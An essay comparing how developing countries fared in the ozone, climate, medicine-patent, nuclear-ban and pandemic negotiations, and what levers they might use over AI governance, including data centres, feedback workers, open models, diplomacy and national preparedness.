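Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC use. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and a vague promise of help, and China and India refused to join. Both governments thought the countries that had caused the problem should pay to solve it. Rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of its CFCs, more than twenty times as much per person as the rest of the world.

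*Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) explains why China and India's refusal to join mattered. The two countries had over a third of the world's population and, by 1989, 16 CFC factories between them. Under the protocol's original terms, growing use in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could have doubled CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four had obeyed the rules.

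In June 1990, rich countries agreed to pay into a fund of up to $240 million over three years, a quarter of it from the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). The basic sum was $160 million, with $40 million to be added if China joined and another $40 million if India did. China said it would join, and a day later India's environment minister said she would urge her government to do the same. When China confirmed its decision a year later, governments raised the fund to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament.

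The treaty's members also pressed other countries to join by restricting trade in CFCs with those that stayed out. China wanted to keep exporting refrigerators, and the money covered most of the cost of switching to other chemicals. India was more reluctant because two-thirds of its CFC users were small or informal businesses that officials hardly knew how to find, and because it feared becoming dependent on chemicals that only foreign companies could make. Pfluger concludes that India joined to get the money and technology and to avoid the trade restrictions.

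The Multilateral Fund (2025) reports that its income had reached $5.06 billion by May 2025 and that its projects had eliminated slightly more of the harmful chemicals than planned. Developing countries hold half of the 14 seats on the committee that spends the money, so Togo and Lesotho sat alongside Japan and the United States in 2025. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. In a 2009 simulation by the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues, continued growth in CFC use destroyed about two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065.

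Even so, the fund has often paid less than recipients thought they needed. *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*, a 1990s critique by the Indian organisation Development Alternatives, puts India's net cost at $1.6 billion, of which the fund had approved about $24 million. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the next three years, nearly half of it left over from earlier budgets. The treaty's technical panel had estimated the need at $1.23–1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Much of the $695 million will help to replace hydrofluorocarbons, which took over from CFCs and warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that developing countries' use of hydrofluorocarbons has been falling since 2023.

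The ozone layer thinned most near the poles and very little over the tropics, although Pfluger writes that ozone loss harms all countries equally. Fair-skinned people, who get skin cancer most easily, also live mainly in rich countries. The governments that paid were therefore protecting their own citizens. China and India had influence, but they did not have to persuade anyone to spend money on a danger that mainly threatened the poor.

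### The climate

In climate negotiations, developing countries have asked rich ones to cut emissions first and to help pay for the damage. They won the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities in 1992 and defended it in Paris in 2015. Abungu and colleagues (2023) credit India's forcefulness for much of the Paris wording, under which rich countries "should" lead with economy-wide cuts while developing countries are only encouraged to move towards them. But it was American negotiators who insisted, in the last hours of the talks, on changing "shall" to "should", because a binding duty might have needed the Senate's approval.

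It is harder to say whether the principle made anyone safer. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the November climate conference in Antalya, compares projections of more than 4°C of warming before the Paris Agreement with about 2.6°C if countries carry out their current plans. Cheaper solar power and batteries account for part of the difference. The principle also had a drawback, since the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set no limits for developing countries, and China's emissions nearly tripled by 2015. But China might have rejected any treaty that limited its emissions, which would have meant a weaker agreement or none.

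Money for climate damage came late. Small island states proposed an insurance pool for rising seas in 1991. Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, traces the bodies that governments set up instead: a mechanism in 2013, an advisory network in 2019 and later a fund, which first invited proposals in 2025. Rich countries accepted the Paris Agreement's article on loss and damage only with a separate decision that it gave no basis for liability or compensation.

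Pledges to the loss and damage fund came to roughly $800 million by late 2025. In 2018 the economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino estimated that climate damage which adaptation cannot prevent would cost developing countries $290–580 billion a year by 2030. The pledges would cover about one day of that damage at the lower figure. Such estimates are very uncertain, but even if this one were ten times too high, the pledges would cover only about ten days.

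Control over a fund does not guarantee that donors will pay into it. Developing countries hold most of the seats on the board of the Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects such as flood defences. At COP31 in Antalya, the fund received pledges of about $50 million (Lee, 2026, *Adaptation Fund Mobilizes $50 Million*), roughly a sixth of its annual target (EconoTimes, 2026, *Adaptation Fund Gets $50.2 Million at COP31*). The United States and Britain promised nothing new. Uganda's environment minister said her delegation was "begging for funds that are not forthcoming". Germany, a large donor, missed its own target of €6 billion for climate finance in 2025 (Eckstein, 2026, *Multilateral climate funds*).

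Much of the money that does arrive is borrowed. Loans made up 89% of a $1.96 billion portfolio of climate and disaster projects in the Philippines, according to Eco-Business' *Philippines seeks adaptation grants at COP31*. A country that borrows to build a sea wall is safer from floods but can borrow less after the next disaster.

### Medicine patents

A 1994 trade agreement required members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to grant 20-year patents on medicines. During the worst years of Africa's AIDS epidemic, patented HIV drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient per year. In June 2001, African governments, joined by Brazil, India and others, asked the WTO to interpret the agreement in a way that protected public health.

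In November 2001, all the members of the World Trade Organization agreed in Doha that each government could choose its own grounds for compulsory licences, which let another company make a patented product without the owner's consent. The organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property already allowed such licences, so the main effect was to make governments less afraid of lawsuits and trade threats. The lawyer Ellen 't Hoen and colleagues found 176 cases between 2001 and 2016 in which countries had used, or moved towards using, exceptions like these.

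Cheap HIV drugs would probably have existed without the Doha declaration. The Indian company Cipla offered a year's treatment for about $350 in February 2001, nine months before the declaration, and India did not have to grant patents on medicines until 2005. Foreign aid then paid for most of the pills. About 400,000 people in developing countries were on treatment at the end of 2003, compared with around 30 million worldwide today. The declaration made it safer to buy drugs that Indian factories could already produce. In 2003, countries without factories got a separate procedure for importing these drugs, but only Rwanda ever completed a purchase under it.

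In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend patents and other intellectual property on Covid-19 vaccines, drugs and tests. More than 100 countries supported them, but the European Union, Britain and Switzerland, which are home to large drug companies, resisted. The WTO's decision in June 2022 applied only to vaccine patents. For five years, it mainly let eligible developing countries export more of the vaccines they made under a compulsory licence. Manufacturers already had more doses than they could sell when it was adopted, and no country appears to have used it. Talks on extending it to drugs and tests failed in 2024.

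The difference between 2001 and 2022 is partly technical. A competent chemist can copy an HIV pill, but copying the newest Covid-19 vaccines required equipment and know-how that a patent waiver does not provide. The vaccines' makers could therefore refuse to help and lose very little.

### The nuclear ban treaty

In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa were among its leaders, along with Austria and Ireland. They got nearly everything they wanted into the text, largely because the nuclear-armed countries did not take part in the negotiations. The treaty took effect in 2021. None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined it, and several are expanding their arsenals.

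Supporters hope that the ban will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful, as the 1997 treaty did for landmines. That hope looks weaker since Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. It may be too early to judge the nuclear ban, but there is no sign so far that it has removed any warheads, and a large nuclear war would still starve people in countries that have signed it.

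A more modest treaty, in which Latin American countries agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of their region, achieved more. The five officially recognised nuclear powers later made binding promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. They gave up little by doing so, which is probably why they agreed.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted its Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Poorer countries had waited for Covid-19 vaccines and wanted a guaranteed share next time. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to reserve 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests for the WHO during a pandemic, with at least half of that as donations. The WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it isn't in force. Countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens, and 60 must then ratify it.

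Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026 for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). The new deadline is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Under the annex, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return would get fair access to the resulting products. In September, delegates were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part and which pathogens the system would cover (Ramakrishnan, 2026, in *WHO*). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on both sharing and access (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026).

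Poorer countries have leverage here because new diseases often appear within their borders. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO members agreed on a system in which flu vaccine makers promise the WHO a share of the vaccine they produce in a pandemic. There has been no flu pandemic since then, so those promises remain untested.

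Withholding samples is a dangerous way to bargain, because a delay could kill people everywhere, including in the country that causes it. It is also becoming less effective. Once someone has published a virus's genetic sequence, a laboratory can design a vaccine without a sample. The United States, where many of the largest vaccine makers are based, also left the WHO in January 2026.

### What separated success from failure

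The table compares these cases on four conditions that seem to have mattered. "Consent" means the countries responsible for the danger, or in control of the remedy, accepted the deal.

| Case | Southern leverage | Southern unity | Money | Consent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Strong: they could make CFCs | High | $5 billion over 34 years | Yes | The danger has greatly shrunk |
| Climate | Strong only for large emitters | Often low | Far below need | Partial | Less warming expected, little compensation |
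| HIV drugs, 2001 | Strong: India could make them | High | Large amounts of aid | Yes, under pressure | Treatment for millions |
| Covid-19 vaccines, 2022 | Weak | Fairly high | None attached | Only to a narrow version | No apparent use |
| Nuclear ban | None over the nuclear powers | High | None | No | No weapons removed |
| Pandemic Agreement | Moderate: pathogen samples | Fairly high | Unsettled | Not yet clear | Not in force |

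Unity appears to matter least. Supporters of the nuclear ban were strongly united. China and India had bargained together over ozone for decades but split over hydrofluorocarbons in 2016, and India still secured a later deadline than China. Leverage and consent usually go together, because a country is harder to refuse if it can do without the other side's cooperation or wreck its plans. These are only a few famous cases, though, and others might suggest something else.

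Pfluger doubts that other treaties can copy the Montreal Protocol. He thinks a similar deal needs clearly defined, affordable payments, balanced by a believable threat of sanctions. The protocol also worked partly because chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. An AI company that gave up a dangerous model would have no equally profitable substitute to sell, unless it could make the same abilities safe.

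The trade restrictions might be easier to copy. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify whether countries regulate AI properly. Members would not import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or export chips to them. This would give poorer countries a reason to join, but they would be avoiding a penalty rather than gaining a benefit. A government that could not afford an AI regulator might lose its access to chips.

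### Three technical levers, tested in 2026

Abungu and colleagues (2023) identify three technical levers that Southern governments could use at home: the data centres where companies might train powerful models, the workers who provide human feedback, and the local developers who modify open models.

In 2023 researchers thought that an AI supercomputer needed a data centre of at least 10 megawatts, and that only about 325 to 1,400 data centres in the world were that large. Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centre capacity in India over ten years, more than a hundred times that minimum. Abungu and colleagues wanted host governments to make companies report large training runs, pause them if a model showed dangerous abilities, and admit inspectors. They acknowledged that American regulation would probably remain the main control on American companies.

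Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend about $15 billion on an AI centre in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the same year that Chinese engineers had carried suitcases of hard drives to Malaysia to train a model on American chips there. But the United States and China still have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI supercomputers. Hosting a data centre that serves Indian users also gives India no say over a model trained in Texas.

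Host governments also have the least leverage when they are deciding on the terms. Before construction, a company can threaten to build in another country. Afterwards it can't move the buildings, and the host could demand inspections, at the risk of scaring off the next investor. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for anyone re-exporting American AI chips. That shows a host country can control what happens to advanced hardware, but Malaysia acted after pressure from the US government, which could have cut off its supply. Malaysia and India have some leverage, though it is limited, and most of the other 130 or so countries have none.

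**Human feedback.** The contractor Sama paid its data workers in Kenya roughly $13–16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggest that governments could raise minimum wages for this work, require psychological support and tax the contractors. They reason that training would then cost more, so fewer companies could afford to build highly capable AI. Rich countries could encourage these measures through conditions on aid and loans.

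The sums are too small for that to work. A developer employing 10,000 such workers at $15 a day for 250 days would pay $37.5 million a year. Tripling their pay would add $75 million, about 0.01% of what five American companies expect to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. The paper accepts that leading companies may simply pay. Contractors can also move the work to a cheaper country, and developers increasingly use feedback from other AI systems, or problems whose answers a computer can check.

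More worryingly, raising raters' pay could make AI less safe. If human feedback became more expensive, a careless company might do less safety training and release the model anyway. Better pay is worth having for the workers' own sake, but a government that wanted safer AI might do more good by helping developers find raters who speak Yoruba or Igala.

Abungu and colleagues feared that someone in India or Singapore might retrain a safe open model into a dangerous one. They cited Vicuna, a small model that researchers trained on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT. Another model rated Vicuna's answers at 92% of ChatGPT's quality. Later tests showed that such copies mostly imitated ChatGPT's confident style and had much less knowledge, but methods have improved since. Abungu and colleagues recommended that developers who modify the most advanced models assess and report the risks, and that the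 riskiest releases require government approval.

This concern has held up better than the other two, because open models are now only months behind the best closed ones, but any single government has little power over it. If 100 countries each had a 1% chance per year that someone there would release a dangerous version of an open model, the chance of a release somewhere would be 63% per year. If ten of those countries enforced perfect rules, it would still be 60%. Skilled developers are concentrated in a few countries, so India's rules would matter more than in this example, but a determined person could work in secret or go abroad. The decision to publish the weights affects everyone who might misuse them, and Chinese companies make most of those decisions for the strongest open models.

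### Diplomacy that could weaken the rules

The fourth lever is diplomatic. Abungu and colleagues argue that stories about what is fair or necessary can change international rules when enough governments adopt them. They point to the Doha declaration, the principle of differentiated responsibilities and the decades in which non-aligned countries pressed for a fairer Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If AI's builders exclude poorer countries, those countries may distrust the resulting rules. Many voters in rich countries, some with family in the South, might also object to the exclusion.

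The examples are persuasive evidence that countries can influence texts by taking part, but weaker evidence that they can change outcomes. Non-aligned countries have demanded nuclear disarmament since the 1960s, and the nuclear powers still have thousands of weapons. AI is similar in that a few countries own the dangerous technology and think their security depends on it. But those countries' companies want to sell AI to everyone, so Southern governments can bargain with access to a market of billions of people.

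Abungu and colleagues also warn that these governments could come to see highly capable AI as essential to their development. Many of them argued in climate talks that a quick move away from fossil fuels would hold back economic growth. If they reason the same way about AI, they might support weaker international rules, relax privacy and labour laws to attract AI companies, and make it easier for someone to build a dangerous system. Abungu and colleagues suggest training conferences where officials would learn about the risks of AI as well as the benefits.

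That was a prediction in 2023, and by 2026 several governments were saying similar things at the United Nations. The World Bank's advice to concentrate on using AI is consistent with their position. But a government that wants AI for tutoring and weather forecasts can still support strict limits on frontier AI, provided its diplomats treat the two as separate issues. AI companies have an obvious interest in blurring the distinction.

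Wider participation could therefore increase the danger. Suppose danger is proportional to computing power, and the United States and China agreed on a rule that halved the danger from every system it covered. With 90% of the computing power, they would cut the total danger by 45%. If they had to weaken the rule to bring in every other country, and it then removed only a fifth of the danger, the total would fall by 20%. The wider agreement would be better only if developers moved so much computing power to other countries that the American and Chinese share fell below 40%.

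The calculation favours the narrow agreement partly because it assumes the two countries would reach one. If they don't, pressure from other countries could be useful. The two might also ignore dangers they don't expect to suffer themselves, such as AI models giving unsafe answers in Hausa or the sudden loss of a service on which a foreign hospital depends. Some Southern governments and campaigners also want stricter rules than the US government does. Whether taking part raises or lowers the risk depends on which governments gain influence and what they want.

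### Alternatives to a seat at the table

A poorer country can also reduce its exposure by improving its national preparedness, which requires no change to global rules and no foreign government's permission. In the risk formula, preparedness lowers vulnerability, while treaties are mostly meant to reduce the hazard.

Bangladesh shows how much preparation can achieve without a treaty to reduce the hazard itself. After a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in 1970, the country built shelters, a warning system and a large network of volunteers, with some foreign help. Cyclone Sidr, a storm of at least similar strength, killed about 3,400 in 2007. The equivalent for AI would be offline copies of hospital records, spare payment systems, staff who can restore a hacked network and laboratories that can detect a new disease. Most of these would also help in disasters unrelated to AI, so the money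 wouldn't be wasted if AI proved less dangerous than pessimists expect. But they would do little against an AI system capable of causing human extinction.

Neighbouring countries can share the cost of disasters. Suppose ten countries each have a 5% chance per year of a disaster costing $1 billion. Alone, each would need a $1 billion reserve to be fully covered. If the disasters are independent, a shared reserve of $2 billion, or $200 million each, is enough in about 99% of years, because three or more disasters rarely happen in the same year.

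Caribbean countries have run a pool of this kind since 2007. It paid Jamaica about $92 million soon after Hurricane Melissa in 2025, but the storm had done nearly $9 billion of damage, so the money was useful mainly because it came quickly. Pooling is cheap because members are unlikely to all suffer large losses at once, and AI could change that. If all ten countries used the same payment software and one attack disabled it everywhere, the pool could pay each country only $200 million towards its $1 billion loss. Shared experts would lose less of their value than shared money in such a case, because a team that worked out how to repair one country's system could repair the others.

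Buying together also gives countries some power over suppliers. In 2003 the Clinton Foundation combined several countries' orders for HIV drugs and persuaded generic manufacturers to charge less than $140 per patient per year. Governments that buy AI services jointly could ask for test results in their own languages, prompt reports of serious failures and several months' notice before a model changes or is withdrawn. A company might accept these terms more readily than a treaty, because it would gain customers. But no contract would have prevented the American export controls of June 2026, and a supplier has little reason to negotiate with a country that spends almost nothing on AI.

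Choosing between global negotiation and local preparation can also set a country's interests against the world's. Suppose a hypothetical country of 50 million people can afford only one of them. Its diplomats could raise the chance of a good global rule by one percentage point, and the rule would halve everyone's risk, so diplomacy would cut risk by an average of 0.5% for 8 billion people. Spending the same money at home would cut the risk by 10%, but only for the country's own citizens. Diplomacy would therefore do eight times as much good worldwide, but a twentieth as much for those citizens. If all 55 members of the African Union shared a single negotiating team, the conflict would ease, because each country might have enough money left for shelters and backups too.
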